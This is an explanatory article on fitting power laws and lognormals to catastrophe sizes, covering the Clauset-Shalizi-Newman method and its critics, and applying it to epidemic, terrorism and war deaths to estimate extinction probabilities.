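# Power law or lognormal: extrapolating from past catastrophes to extinction and AI risk

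## Fitting a power law and testing it: the method of Clauset, Shalizi and Newman

Estimates of the chance of an extreme catastrophe often start from the sizes of past ones. Wars, epidemics and other disasters vary so widely in size that a few events account for most of the deaths, yet none on record has come close to killing everyone. Estimating the probability of human extinction this way therefore means fitting a curve to a few dozen recorded events and extending it far past the largest. Corral (2020), in *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics*, reanalysed a list of 72 epidemics that each killed at least 1,000 people, from the plague of Athens in 429 BC to COVID-19. The worst, the Black Death, killed roughly 140 million. An epidemic that killed all of today's eight billion people would be nearly 60 times larger.

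### The curves and their exponents

In a heavy-tailed distribution, the chance of very large values falls more slowly than any exponential. The two that matter most here are the power law and the lognormal. A power law has a density (the probability per unit of size) proportional to x^−α, where x is the size of the event and α is the exponent. In a lognormal distribution, the logarithm of the size follows a normal (bell) curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ.

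Under a power law, a tenfold increase in size makes an event rarer by the same factor at every size. Corral describes a lognormal as behaving like a power law whose exponent rises slowly with size. The local exponent of its density is 1 + (ln x − μ)/σ², which rises by about 2.3/σ² with each tenfold increase in size. When σ is large, this rise is hard to see within the data, but it continues at sizes beyond them.

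Risk estimates usually need the survival probability, the chance that an event is at least a given size. For a power law that holds above some size x_min, it is

P(X ≥ x) = (x / x_min)^−(α − 1).

The survival function's exponent is α − 1, because adding up the density over all larger sizes lowers the power by one. The two exponents are easy to confuse. With α = 1.5, a tenfold increase in size multiplies the survival probability by 10^−0.5, or 0.32. Using 1.5 as the survival exponent gives 0.032 instead, which is too low by a factor of ten, and the error grows tenfold with each further tenfold increase in size.

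Both conventions are in use. Corral's exponent of 0.34 for epidemics is a survival exponent, so α = 1.34. The economist Robin Hanson also ranked dangers by survival exponent in *Rah Power Laws*, since giant events account for more of the harm when the exponent is lower. His exponent of 0.41 for war deaths corresponds to α = 1.41.

### Why a straight line proves little

The logarithm of a power law's density is ln p(x) = −α ln x + constant, which is a straight line on a plot with logarithmic axes. For about a century, researchers drew a histogram on such axes, fitted a line by least squares and read α off the slope. Many then cited a high R², the share of the variance the line accounts for, as evidence that the data followed a power law.

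Clauset, Shalizi and Newman set out to replace this practice in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, which they circulated in June 2007 and SIAM Review published in 2009. Aaron Clauset, a computer scientist, came to the subject through his work on severe terrorist attacks, as he recounted in *Power laws and all that jazz* (2007). Cosma Shalizi, a statistician, had long complained about unsound power-law claims, especially those of theoretical physicists, and repeated the complaint in *So You Think You Have a Power Law* (2007). Their stated aim was only to show whether data are consistent with a power law and perhaps to rule out some rivals, since an analyst can rarely be certain that data come from a power law.

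To test the old methods, Clauset, Shalizi and Newman generated two sets of 10,000 numbers, one continuous and one of whole numbers, from power laws with α = 2.5 and tried to recover the exponent. Least-squares fits to the histograms gave values from about 1.2 to 1.5, with error bars of 0.1 or smaller, far too small to reflect the actual error. An analyst who believed α = 1.4 would overstate the chance of a tenfold larger event by a factor of about thirteen. Fits to the survival curve came closer, at 2.37 to 2.57, but their error bars were still unreliable. More data does not fix the problem. Newman had earlier fitted a line to a histogram of a million such numbers in *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* and got 2.26.

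A high R² does not make the method reliable, because a lognormal can stay close to a straight line over many orders of magnitude, and even a curve that fits poorly still accounts for much of the variance. A low R² would count against a power law, but Clauset and colleagues point out that low values are rare whatever the true distribution.

Shalizi (2009) gave students the example of the wandering albatross in *Comparing Heavy-Tailed Distributions*. In 1996 Viswanathan and colleagues plotted flight times from sensors on the birds' legs, saw a straight line and concluded that the flights followed a power law. Edwards and colleagues found in 2007 that the longest "flights" included many hours the birds had spent sitting on their nests. After they corrected for this, the longest flight fell from 99 hours to 20 and the points lay on a curve.

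### Step one: the exponent and the cutoff

The recipe that Clauset and colleagues proposed has three steps and is still in use: *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* (2026) applies it to insurance losses from cyber-attacks. Step one estimates α by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the value that makes the observed sizes most probable. Few data sets follow a power law all the way down, so the fit uses only events above a lower cutoff, x_min. These n events are the tail sample. Multiplying their densities together and taking the logarithm gives

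ln L = n ln(α − 1) − n ln x_min − α Σ ln(x_i / x_min),

and setting the derivative with respect to α to zero gives

α = 1 + n / Σ ln(x_i / x_min), with standard error (α − 1)/√n.

This formula doesn't require choosing bins or fitting a line. On the two artificial data sets, it and its whole-number counterpart gave 2.50 and 2.49.

In a small example, five disasters kill 1,500, 2,000, 4,000, 10,000 and 100,000 people, and x_min is 1,000. Dividing each death toll by 1,000 and taking natural logarithms gives 0.405, 0.693, 1.386, 2.303 and 4.605, which add up to 9.39. The estimated α is therefore 1 + 5/9.39, or about 1.53, with a standard error of 0.53/√5, or about 0.24.

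The largest event supplies almost half of that sum, and without it α would be 1.84. On the fitted curve, a disaster above the cutoff has about a 0.7 percent chance of killing at least 10 million people. That chance rises to 7 percent if α is one standard error lower and falls to 0.08 percent if α is one standard error higher. Hanel, Corominas-Murtra and colleagues (2018), in *Fitting Power-laws in empirical data with estimators that work for all exponents*, warn that small errors in the exponent can produce dramatically wrong estimates for extreme events. They add that the formula assumes that sizes have no upper limit, which is not true of deaths, and that it works very well for exponents between 1.5 and 3.5. Corral's exponent of 1.34 for epidemics lies outside that range.

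Clauset and colleagues suggest 50 tail events as a rule of thumb for a reliable α, if the cutoff is right. A cutoff that is too low biases α by including events that do not follow the power law, and one that is too high discards good data. They choose the cutoff by trying every candidate, refitting α each time and keeping the one with the smallest Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) distance. This distance is the largest gap, at any size, between the share of tail events at least that large and the share expected from the fitted curve. In the example above it is 0.19, just below 1,500, because the curve places 19 percent of events between 1,000 and 1,500 and the sample has none there. *Power-law distributions in binned empirical data* (2012) traces this method to earlier work by Clauset, Young and Gleditsch.

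That example also shows a weakness of the KS distance, which responds mostly to the crowded region just above the cutoff. Far out in the tail, both curves approach zero, so the gap between them has to be small. The documentation of the software package *Powerlaw* (2013) describes the measure as "notably insensitive" to differences at the tails. Clauset and colleagues knew this and tried alternatives, but these either gave similar results or discarded too much data. This matters for extrapolation because the biggest disasters have little effect on where the fit begins.

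The rule also doesn't always find the best cutoff. Drees, Janßen and colleagues (2018), in *On a minimum distance procedure for threshold selection in tail analysis*, applied it to simulated data that followed a power law throughout, so the best cutoff would have kept all of it. In large samples the rule discarded more than a quarter of the data about one time in four, and more than half about 8 percent of the time. The variance of the estimated exponent was 88 percent larger than necessary. Because the usual standard error is calculated as if the cutoff were known, nominal 95 percent intervals missed the true value more than 8 percent of the time with samples of 100 and 1,000.

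Corral and González (2018), in *Power-law size distributions in geoscience revisited*, object that choosing the cutoff with the smallest KS distance has no justification, that the method does not extend to power laws with an upper limit, and that it sometimes rejects simulated data that do have a power-law tail. Corral, Deluca and Ferrer-i-Cancho (2012), in *A practical recipe to fit discrete power-law distributions*, had already made the last point. Corral's preferred rule runs a goodness-of-fit test at each cutoff and takes the smallest cutoff with a p-value above 0.20. This keeps as much data as the test allows, but the chosen fit tends to be close to rejection. For the 72 epidemics, the rule set the cutoff at about 33,000 deaths, which left 43 events and a p-value of about 0.20. When Corral raised the cutoff to about 360,000 deaths, α rose from 1.34 to 1.45.

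### Step two: the goodness-of-fit test

Maximum likelihood returns an α for any data whatever, including data that are nothing like a power law. Step two asks whether the data lie further from the fitted curve than chance would explain. The procedure runs as follows:

1. Fit α and x_min to the real data and record the KS distance.
2. Generate an artificial data set of the same total size. Each value comes either from the fitted power law, with probability equal to the tail's share of the real data, or from a random pick among the real events below the cutoff.
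3. Fit a new α and a new x_min to the artificial set, and record its KS distance from its own fitted curve.
4. Repeat many times. The p-value is the fraction of artificial sets whose distance is larger than the real one.

About 2,500 artificial sets make p accurate to roughly 0.01. The refitting in the third item is essential because fitting a curve to a data set brings the curve close to that data. Shalizi showed in his lecture that ignoring this makes the fit look better than it is.

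Clauset and colleagues reject the power law if p is 0.1 or less. A high p-value therefore favors the power law, whereas in most tests researchers hope for a low one. But a high p-value means only that the test has not ruled out the power law. Another curve may fit as well or better, and with around 100 observations the test often cannot reject a power law even when the data come from a lognormal. Shalizi asked students whether their test would detect data that didn't follow the power law, and with a small tail sample it often would not. *Bitcoin's Power Law* (2026) reports that eight of eleven runs of the test on Bitcoin data rejected the power law, and attributes two of the passes to a shortened tail that left the test too weak to detect a wrong curve.

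The test also assumes that the events are independent draws from one stationary process, meaning one whose rules do not change over time. *Statistical Laws in Complex Systems* (2024) says that data from complex systems violate independence in "virtually every case of interest". In *Testing statistical laws in complex systems*, Gerlach and Altmann (2019) ran the test on artificial series that followed a power law exactly but in which each value depended on the one before. The test wrongly rejected the power law far more often than it should have, and almost always did so in long series. A series of 100,000 values held only as much information as about 245 independent draws. Dependence also makes the error bar on α too narrow, and this remains a problem when disaster data pass the test.

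Stationarity, the assumption that the distribution stays the same over time, is no safer. Corral's list of epidemics has a single entry between 735 and 1485 and about one every two years after 2000. Corral attributes this mainly to missing records, and adds that medieval and modern epidemics spread differently and meet different countermeasures. A curve fitted to the whole list therefore describes a mixture of epidemics that spread and were recorded under different conditions.

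Clauset and colleagues ran the first two steps on 24 data sets for which earlier writers had proposed a power law, from word counts in *Moby Dick* to deaths in terrorist attacks. Seventeen passed. The seven that failed included the intensities of Californian earthquakes and the sizes of wildfires, both textbook examples of power laws. Hanson's ranking, which took its exponents from this study, had put earthquakes among the four dangers to worry about most, but a low exponent means little if the power law does not fit the data.

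Wars passed. The data cover 115 wars from 1816 to 1980, with intensity measured as battle deaths per 10,000 of the combined populations of the warring nations:

| Quantity | Value for war intensity |
|---|---|
| Wars in the data set | 115 |
| Largest intensity | 382 |
| Lower cutoff x_min | 2.1 ± 3.5 |
| Wars in the tail sample | 70 ± 14 |
| Exponent α | 1.7 ± 0.2 |
| Goodness-of-fit p | 0.20 |

With α = 1.7, multiplying a war's intensity by ten multiplies its survival probability by 0.20. Varying α by its published standard error of 0.2 gives factors from 0.13 to 0.32. The simple formula would give a standard error of 0.08 for 70 events. The published error is presumably larger because it includes the uncertainty in the cutoff, which is larger than the cutoff itself. Such uncertainty is not surprising with 70 events, since Clauset and colleagues needed about 1,000 tail events to locate the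 cutoff well in a deliberately hard simulation.

Intensity can never exceed 10,000, and a war between small countries can have a higher intensity than a much deadlier one between large countries, so these figures are not comparable with later fits to absolute numbers of war deaths. *Power Laws Associated with Self-Organized Criticality* (2025) lists war intensity among the data sets in which the finite size of the system distorts the fit. The fitted range is also short, from 2.1 to 382, a factor of about 180.

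A p-value of 0.20 does not rule out a power law for wars or show that it fits better than other distributions. The third step of the method is a likelihood ratio test, which compares the fitted power law with alternatives such as the lognormal on the same tail sample.

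## Comparing the power law with the lognormal, and why the data rarely decide

The likelihood ratio test asks which of two fitted curves makes the recorded sizes more probable. Clauset and colleagues fit both by maximum likelihood. At each event they take the difference between the logarithms of the two densities, and they add up the differences:

R = Σ [ln p_power law(x_i) − ln p_lognormal(x_i)].

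A positive R favors the power law and a negative R favors the lognormal, but chance can push R in either direction. A method developed by the econometrician Quang Vuong estimates the size of this effect as about s√n, where s is the standard deviation of the n differences. If both distributions are equally close to the truth, the normalized ratio R/(s√n) follows a standard normal curve, and the p-value is the probability of a ratio at least as far from zero as the one observed.

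If p is below 0.1, the sign of R determines whether the test favors the power law or the lognormal. Otherwise, the result is "undecided". A low p therefore makes the comparison trustworthy, whereas in the goodness-of-fit test it counts against the power law. In simulations, Clauset and colleagues misclassified many moderate-sized samples when they used the sign of R alone. When they counted only results with p below 0.05, the errors fell to a few in a thousand, but many samples were left undecided.

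The table gives results for five of their 24 data sets, with p-values in parentheses. The last column gives R itself, and the other two give normalized ratios. An exponential cut-off is a factor that makes a power law fall off faster beyond some large size.

| Data set | Tail events | Against lognormal | Against exponential | Against power law with cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wars | 70 | −0.737 (0.46) | 3.68 (<0.01) | −0.847 (0.19) |
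| Terrorist attacks | 547 | −0.278 (0.78) | 2.46 (0.01) | −0.077 (0.70) |
| Blackouts | 59 | −0.412 (0.68) | 1.21 (0.23) | −0.382 (0.38) |
| HTTP file sizes | 6,794 | 1.77 (0.08) | 11.8 (<0.01) | 0.000 (1.00) |
| Californian earthquakes | 11,697 | −7.14 (<0.01) | 11.6 (<0.01) | −24.4 (<0.01) |

For wars, terrorist attacks and blackouts, the comparison between the power law and the lognormal is inconclusive. The war and terrorism data rule out an exponential, which is good evidence of a heavy tail but doesn't show which heavy-tailed distribution fits best. The blackout data don't rule out even the exponential. Clauset and colleagues could rule out the lognormal for only one of the 24 data sets, HTTP file sizes (the amounts of data returned by web requests), and the power law had failed the goodness-of-fit test for that data set.

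The earthquake data give a clear result. With 11,697 events in the tail, adding an exponential cut-off to the power law makes the data about 40 billion times (e^24.4) more probable.

The power law and the lognormal are nearly interchangeable within the range of the data. But an undecided test still matters, because Clauset and colleagues warn that predictions of rare, large events "can differ enormously" between curves that the data cannot distinguish.

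### Why a lognormal tail looks like a power law

A lognormal resembles a power law more closely when σ is large, because its local exponent rises by 2.3/σ² with each tenfold increase in size. The rise is about 1.5 when σ = 1.25, which is easy to see, but only 0.18 when σ = 3.6. The war data span a factor of about 180 in size, and over that range the exponent of the broader lognormal would rise by 0.4. This would be hard to detect, because the published error on α for wars is 0.2 and few of the 70 wars lie near the top of the range, where the change would show.

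The resemblance goes further, because a power law is a limiting case of a lognormal tail. Let y = ln(x/x_min) and c = (ln x_min − μ)/σ². Expanding the square in the lognormal density gives, above the cutoff,

p(x) ∝ x^−(1 + c) · exp(−y²/(2σ²)).

The first factor is a power law with α = 1 + c. The second bends the line downward on logarithmic axes. If σ² grows without limit while μ/σ² stays fixed (which sends μ to minus infinity), the second factor approaches 1, leaving only the power law.

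A lognormal tail can therefore always fit at least as well as a power law. It has one more parameter, the curvature 1/(2σ²), and the statistical question is whether the data show a nonzero curvature.

Vuong's p-values assume that neither family of curves contains the other, but the lognormal family includes the power law as a limit. *Bitcoin UTXO Values Are Heavy-Tailed but Not Power-Law Distributed* (Baquero and Menezes, 2026) rejects the p-values for this comparison and reports them only as descriptive values. It instead compares the lognormal's advantage in fit with the advantage it gains on simulated data that follow a power law. The p-values for wars and terrorism are thus rough guides. The positive ratio for HTTP sizes is also suspect, since a lognormal free to approach the limit would have fit at least as well as the power law. Presumably the fitting program restricted the lognormal's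 parameters or stopped too early.

### How many events it takes

Clauset and colleagues drew samples from a power law with α = 2.5, a lognormal with μ = 0.3 and σ = 2, and an exponential. With 100 or fewer points, samples from all three passed the goodness-of-fit test for a power law on average. The p-values for the lognormal and exponential fell below 0.1 only in larger samples. A higher cutoff raises the number of events needed to rule out a power law, because it leaves fewer events in the tail and a shorter range in which to see a bend.

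Mansfield (2016), in *Numerical tools for obtaining power-law representations of heavy-tailed datasets*, showed that power laws can fit the tails of broad lognormals over many orders of magnitude. A good power-law fit across a wide range of sizes therefore does not rule out a lognormal.

*Gibrat's law for cities* (Malevergne, Pisarenko and Sornette, 2009) applied a better test for telling the two distributions apart, which Joan del Castillo and Pedro Puig developed in 1999. If x follows a power law above a cutoff u, then ln(x/u) follows an exponential distribution, whose standard deviation equals its mean. If x is lognormal, ln(x/u) follows a normal curve cut off at zero, and its standard deviation is smaller than its mean. The test divides the standard deviation by the mean and rejects the power law when the result is too far below 1. Among unbiased tests (those at least as likely to reject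 a false power law as a true one), it has the best chance of detecting a lognormal.

Malevergne and colleagues applied this test to a dispute over US city populations. Jan Eeckhout had argued in 2004 that the whole distribution was lognormal, and Moshe Levy replied in 2009 that the largest cities departed from it. The test accepted a power law with α of about 2.4 for roughly the 1,000 largest cities, but rejected it when smaller cities were included. Eeckhout's lognormal had σ = 1.25, so its curvature should have been easy to detect among 1,000 cities. The result is therefore strong evidence against that lognormal, but it can't exclude a much broader one that applies only to the tail, because such a curve can be arbitrarily close to a power law.

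Most disaster records are far shorter. *The power law in human mobility is a mixture artifact* (2026) reports that when such tail tests were run on simulated lognormal data, the largest 100 points passed as a power law in 90 percent of runs, and even the largest 500 passed in half.

### Epidemics: one record, two answers

The tail of epidemic deaths is disputed. Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, compiled the list of 72 epidemics and concluded that deaths have an extremely heavy power-law tail. One of their arguments is that if the distribution had a finite mean, the largest event's share of all deaths should shrink toward zero as events accumulate. In the epidemic record it does not, and the Black Death alone accounts for almost 40 percent of the total.

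Corral fitted a lognormal to the same list and drew simulated sets of 72 epidemics from it. A lognormal has a finite mean, so the share must shrink toward zero as events accumulate, but 72 events were too few to show this. The simulated sets behaved like the real one on this measure and the others Corral tried. They also reproduced the upward drift in the estimated exponent as the cutoff rises, which a lognormal predicts and a pure power law does not.

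Corral's published fits make it possible to compare the two curves at any size. For the power law, which covers 43 of the 72 epidemics,

P(X ≥ x) = (43/72) · (x/33,100)^−0.344.

The lognormal starts at 1,000 deaths, with μ = 10.43 and σ = 3.60. Its probability of at least x deaths is the area under the standard normal curve above (ln x − μ)/σ, divided by the corresponding area for x = 1,000. The next table gives the chance that an epidemic with at least 1,000 deaths reaches each size. These probabilities are calculated from the fits and were not published by Corral.

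| Deaths | Power law | Lognormal | Share of the 72 epidemics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 18% | 21% | 25% |
| 138 million (largest on record) | 3.4% | 1.3% | 1.4% |
| 8 billion | 0.84% | 0.035% | none |

The curves nearly agree at 1 million deaths, but at 8 billion the power law's figure is 24 times the lognormal's. They diverge because the lognormal's local exponent rises from about 1.26 at 1 million deaths to 1.64 at 138 million and 1.95 at 8 billion, while the power law's stays at 1.34.

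We can't choose between the power law and the lognormal based on the largest recorded epidemic. The power law predicts that 2.4 of the 72 epidemics would have killed at least 138 million people, and only one did. But if the power law were correct, we would still see one or none about 30 percent of the time.

Del Castillo and Puig's test does not decide between the two distributions either. Corral found that it accepts a power law for the 21 largest epidemics, each with more than about 360,000 deaths, but rejects it in favor of the lognormal when smaller epidemics are added. That counts against the 43-event power law in the table. But in every dataset simulated from a lognormal, the largest events also passed as a power law, 23 of them on average. The result for the 21 real epidemics is therefore what a lognormal would produce, but it is also compatible with a true power law that starts at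 360,000 deaths, for which Corral estimates α at 1.45. Extending that power law to 8 billion deaths gives a probability of 0.32 percent, about nine times the lognormal's figure.

No epidemic can kill more people than exist, and Cirillo and Taleb build this limit into their method. They stretch the scale of deaths so that the world population, then 7.7 billion, lies at infinity. They then fit the tail on the stretched scale and convert the results back. The stretching hardly changes the recorded death tolls. Corral calculates that it raises the Black Death's from 137.5 million to 138.7 million. The cap rules out impossible death tolls but only moderately lowers the chance of near-extinction. If the power law Corral fitted to 43 events holds on the stretched scale, the chance of an epidemic killing at least 90 percent of humanity is about 0.64 percent, compared with 0.88 percent without the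 cap.

The lognormal also gives reason for concern. Corral calculated that, under the fitted lognormal, epidemics that pass 1 million deaths kill about 109 million people on average, compared with an average of 21 million for the 18 such epidemics on record.

### Extreme value theory

Cirillo and Taleb used extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, so they did not need to assume a power law at the outset. Under one of its theorems, for independent draws from a wide class of distributions, the amounts by which events exceed a threshold approach a generalized Pareto distribution as the threshold rises. The shape of this distribution depends on a parameter ξ. A positive ξ means a power-law tail with α = 1 + 1/ξ, a lognormal has ξ = 0 in the limit, and a negative ξ means that sizes have an upper bound.

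In principle, then, estimating ξ would settle the question. Cirillo and Taleb estimated ξ = 1.62, with a standard error of 0.52, from the 25 epidemics that killed more than about 200,000 people. The estimate is about three standard errors above zero and corresponds to an α of about 1.62.

But the theorem describes a limit, and a broad lognormal approaches it extremely slowly. Corral derived the average ξ from fitting a power law to lognormal data above a given cutoff. For the lognormal fitted to epidemics, the formula gives 2.3 at a cutoff of 200,000 deaths, 1.2 at 138 million and still 0.9 at 8 billion. It would give a ξ close to zero, the value that distinguishes a lognormal, only at cutoffs far larger than any possible epidemic. Corral adds that this way of estimating ξ can never return zero or a negative number. Cirillo and Taleb's generalized Pareto fit could have done so, but a lognormal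 would also be expected to give a clearly positive ξ at their threshold.

Much uncertainty also remains within a single family of curves. Without the cap, their fitted tail gives about a 0.11 percent chance of reaching 8 billion deaths. Moving ξ by one standard error in either direction, with the other parameter fixed, gives a range of 0.01 to 0.39 percent, which includes the lognormal's 0.035 percent.

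### What larger records can settle

Earthquake catalogues contain thousands of events, and physics constrains the tail independently of the fit. The usual power law for seismic moment, a measure of earthquake size, has an α of about 1.65, which implies an infinite mean. That is impossible on a finite planet, so above some size the tail must fall off faster than the power law.

Serra and Corral (2015), in *Deviation from power law of the global seismic moment distribution*, compared how well a pure power law and two versions with an exponential cut-off fit the sizes of 6,150 shallow earthquakes from 1977 to 2013. The test clearly rejected the pure power law when the data ended in any year from 1980 until just before the great Sumatra earthquake of December 2004. With Sumatra included, it no longer rejected the pure power law against one of the cut-off versions, but it continued to do so against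 the other until the Tohoku earthquake of 2011. Serra and Corral still prefer this second version, because simulated power laws could not reproduce the strong earlier evidence for a cut-off.

Two earthquakes out of 6,150 were enough to change the conclusion. An analyst working in 2003 would have had statistically significant evidence for a cut-off and would have placed it too low. Its position is still uncertain. Corral and Serra (2019), in *Time window to constrain the corner value of the global seismic-moment distribution*, found that under one model it could lie anywhere from magnitude 8.6 to 10.2, a factor of about 250 in seismic moment. They expect this range to narrow substantially by the end of the century.

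Regional results also conflict. Corral and González found a power law with no upper cut-off for Californian earthquakes, whereas Clauset and colleagues had found overwhelming evidence of a cut-off. The two studies presumably used different catalogues and measures of size.

Baquero and Menezes had far more data. They examined the sizes of unspent amounts in the Bitcoin ledger at eight dates between 2012 and 2025, with 170 million entries at the last date. They rejected the power law at all eight. At the last date, the fitted line overshot the data a hundredfold before it reached the largest entry, and it gave a positive probability to amounts larger than all the bitcoin in existence. But at only two of the eight dates could they clearly tell which of two replacements fit better, the lognormal or the power law with a cut-off.

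### Whether a mechanism can decide

When the statistics are inconclusive, Clauset and colleagues recommend asking which process produced the data. Malevergne and colleagues show how delicate that argument can be. Suppose a city's size is multiplied each year by a random factor a:

S_t = a_t · S_(t−1).

The logarithm of the size is then a sum of random terms. By the central limit theorem the sum approaches a normal curve, so the sizes approach a lognormal. Now add a small positive amount each year, such as a trickle of immigrants:

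S_t = a_t · S_(t−1) + ε_t.

If the factors shrink cities on average (the mean of ln a is negative), sizes settle into a distribution with a power-law tail. Its survival exponent k is the positive solution of E[a^k] = 1, where E denotes the average. For example, if a city doubles with probability one third and halves with probability two thirds, k = 1 and α = 2. The exponent does not depend on the size of ε. However small ε is, it keeps cities from shrinking to nothing, so a rare run of growth can still make them large.

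Knowing that disasters grow multiplicatively is therefore not enough to choose between the curves. The choice may depend on a small effect at the bottom of the scale, which records of large events do not show. A finite sample can also mislead in the opposite direction from the epidemic simulations. In the wealth model of *Role of volatility mixing in wealth condensation transition* (2026), a lognormal sometimes fitted small simulated populations better, but as the population grew, the power law fitted better over a wider range of conditions.

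Corral considers a more specific mechanism for epidemics, using a model in which each infected person infects R₀ others on average. Outbreaks stay small if R₀ is below 1, and either die out early or grow without limit if it is above 1. If R₀ is exactly 1, deaths follow a power law with α = 1.5. Large epidemics might end up near that point because people respond to rising deaths by reducing transmission. This gives some theoretical reason to expect a power law, with an exponent not far from the estimates of 1.34 and 1.45. But Corral calls the scenario highly idealized. It assumes that control measures work, and it leaves out the finite size of the population, which matters most for an epidemic large enough to threaten everyone.

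## Extending the curve to extinction: wars and terrorism

The choice between a power law and a lognormal matters more the further the curve has to extend beyond the data. For the attacks of September 11, 2001, it doesn't have to extend far. In *Estimating the Historical and Future Probabilities of Large Terrorist Events*, Clauset and Woodard (2013) asked how surprising an attack of that size was, given a record of 13,274 deadly attacks from 1968 to 2007. They removed the attack on New York, which killed 2,749 people in their data. The largest remaining event was a 2007 truck bombing in Sinjar, Iraq, with about 500 deaths, so the curve had to extend to five or six times that size.

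They then drew a new set of attacks at random from the remaining ones, with replacement, and fitted a curve to its tail. They used this curve to calculate the chance that at least one attack would kill 2,749 people or more. They repeated this 10,000 times, averaged the results, and used their spread to get the intervals below. One of the curves is a stretched exponential, which falls more slowly than an exponential but eventually faster than any power law.

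| Curve fitted to the tail | Chance of at least one such attack, 1968–2007 | 90 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Power law, cutoff fixed at 10 deaths | 30% | 20–41% |
| Power law, cutoff estimated each time | 35% | 18–67% |
| Stretched exponential | 19% | 12–27% |
| Lognormal | 11% | 6–17% |

The highest estimate is about three times the lowest, and none of them implies that the attack was extremely unlikely. This conclusion is fairly robust because all the curves stay close together over such a short extrapolation. Clauset and Woodard also tested their procedure on artificial power-law data, and its estimates were only a few percent off with 100 or more events. The test supports using the procedure on data that follow a power law, but it doesn't show that terrorism data do.

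The agreement also depends on which curves they tried. Mohler (2013), in *Discussion of "Estimating the Historical and Future Probabilities of Large Terrorist Events"*, re-examined attacks with explosives, for which Clauset and Woodard had estimated a 37 percent chance. Their fitted curve did not match the 40 to 50 deadliest attacks. Fitting a second power law to attacks with more than 80 deaths lowered the estimate to about 4 percent, though Mohler conceded that 43 attacks may be too few to fit a tail. Clauset and Woodard (2013), in *Rejoinder of "Estimating the Historical and Future Probabilities of Large Terrorist Events"*, replied that flexible curves are prone to overfitting. They gave the power law some priority because it was the only candidate with a published mechanism to explain the sizes of attacks. But they acknowledged that there is no clear statistical way to reconcile plausible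 curves that disagree.

Forecasting adds another unknown, the number of future attacks. Deadly attacks had risen from 180 in 1999 to 3,555 in 2006, so Clauset and Woodard considered three scenarios for 2012–2021:

| Deadly attacks per year | Power law | Stretched exponential | Lognormal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 12% | 7% | 4% |
| 2,000 | 46% | 31% | 19% |
| 10,000 | 94% | 82% | 64% |

As Mohler pointed out, the forecasts range from 0.04 to 0.94 mostly because of uncertainty about how often attacks will happen. Changing the curve never changes the forecast by more than a factor of three if the number of attacks is fixed, while changing the number of attacks under the power law changes it by a factor of eight.

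Extending the same power law (α = 2.4) to human extinction gives a chance of about 3 in 10 billion that at least one of 13,274 attacks would kill 8 billion people. But this assumes that attacks with guns, knives and truck bombs follow the same curve up to a death toll nearly 3 million times that of September 11. Mohler doubted that some of these weapons could kill even 10,000 people.

### Interstate wars

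In the 1940s the meteorologist Lewis Fry Richardson proposed that wars break out at random at a constant rate and that their sizes follow a power law, a claim now known as Richardson's law. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) tested both claims on 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003, measuring size by battle deaths, which exclude civilians. For the 51 wars above a cutoff of 7,061 battle deaths, the power law's exponent was 1.53 ± 0.07, and it passed the goodness-of-fit test with a p-value of 0.78. New wars began every 1.91 years on average, and their timing was also consistent with Richardson's model.

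The largest war in the record, the Second World War, caused 16.6 million battle deaths. Eight billion is about 480 times as many. Extending the power law that far gives, for any one war,

P(X ≥ 8 billion) = (51/95) · (8,000,000,000 / 7,061)^−0.53 ≈ 0.00033,

or about 3 in 10,000. Moving α by one standard error in either direction gives a range from 1.3 to 8.8 in 10,000. This is far higher than the figure for terrorism because the exponent is lower. A tenfold increase in size divides the survival probability by 3.4 for wars and by 25 for terrorist attacks.

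The range covers only the error in α and assumes the power law is correct. The likelihood ratio test could not distinguish a power law from a lognormal for war intensities, and a sample of 51 wars is probably too small to do so for battle deaths.

Counting only combatants makes the estimate too low for a given curve. If one civilian dies for every combatant, 4 billion battle deaths would be enough to kill everyone, and the estimate rises to about 5 in 10,000. In the Second World War, civilian deaths outnumbered battle deaths by about three to one.

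### From one war to a century

The political scientist Bear Braumoeller reached nearly the same result in the book *Only the Dead*. Under Braumoeller's power law, a war has a 1 in 200 chance of being at least twice as deadly as the Second World War, and a 3 in 10,000 chance of causing 8 billion battle deaths. The agreement is weak confirmation because both estimates extend a power law fitted to much the same wars.

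Stephen Clare, a researcher on conflict between great powers, turned Braumoeller's figure into a probability for the rest of this century. Clare first doubled it to 6 in 10,000 to allow for civilian deaths, and then considered two hypotheses:

- If the risk of war has not changed, a new war starts every two years. Over 77 years this gives about a 2.3 percent chance of an extinction-level war.
- If peace has become more durable since 1945, wars are 80 percent less frequent and half as likely to escalate that far. This gives about 0.2 percent.

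Clare gave the first hypothesis a weight of 35 percent and the second 65 percent, for a total of just under 1 percent.

The war record provides little evidence for choosing between these hypotheses. Clauset simulated histories in which the risk never changed, and 62 percent of them contained a stretch at least as peaceful as 1940–2003. The present pattern would have to last about another hundred years to be statistically significant evidence of a change. Clauset also called it a "profound mystery" that the record looks stationary, given how much populations, states and weapons have changed.

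Clare later lowered the estimate for extinction. *Great power conflict problem profile summary and highlights* gives a range of 0.05 to 2 percent for an existential catastrophe caused by war this century, a broader category that also includes a collapse of civilization from which humanity never fully recovers. Five forecasters from the group Samotsvety had put the chance of an extinction-level war at 0.1 percent. They doubted that the power law would hold for wars that large, since killing everyone in a war seems very hard.

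### Grilo's 111 curves

Vasco Grilo, who writes about catastrophic risk, objected that most of Clare's estimate comes from the power law. Grilo used annual combatant deaths as a share of world population from 1816 to 2014, and assumed that combatants make up half of all war deaths. Grilo chose annual shares because a very long war could kill 8 billion people without causing extinction, since births continue during wars and world population grew during both world wars.

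Clauset criticizes dividing war deaths by world population because it implies that doubling Canada's population would increase the violence of a war in Yemen. That is a good objection to using shares to judge whether war is declining, but the share of people killed is the measure that matters for extinction.

Grilo took the deadliest 10 percent of years and fitted all 111 types of distribution in a standard software library. The power law gave an annual extinction probability of 0.0122 percent, almost the same as Clare's 0.0124 percent, so using annual shares instead of deaths per war made little difference. The choice of distribution mattered much more. A generalized Pareto distribution gave exactly zero, because the fitted version had an upper limit below extinction.

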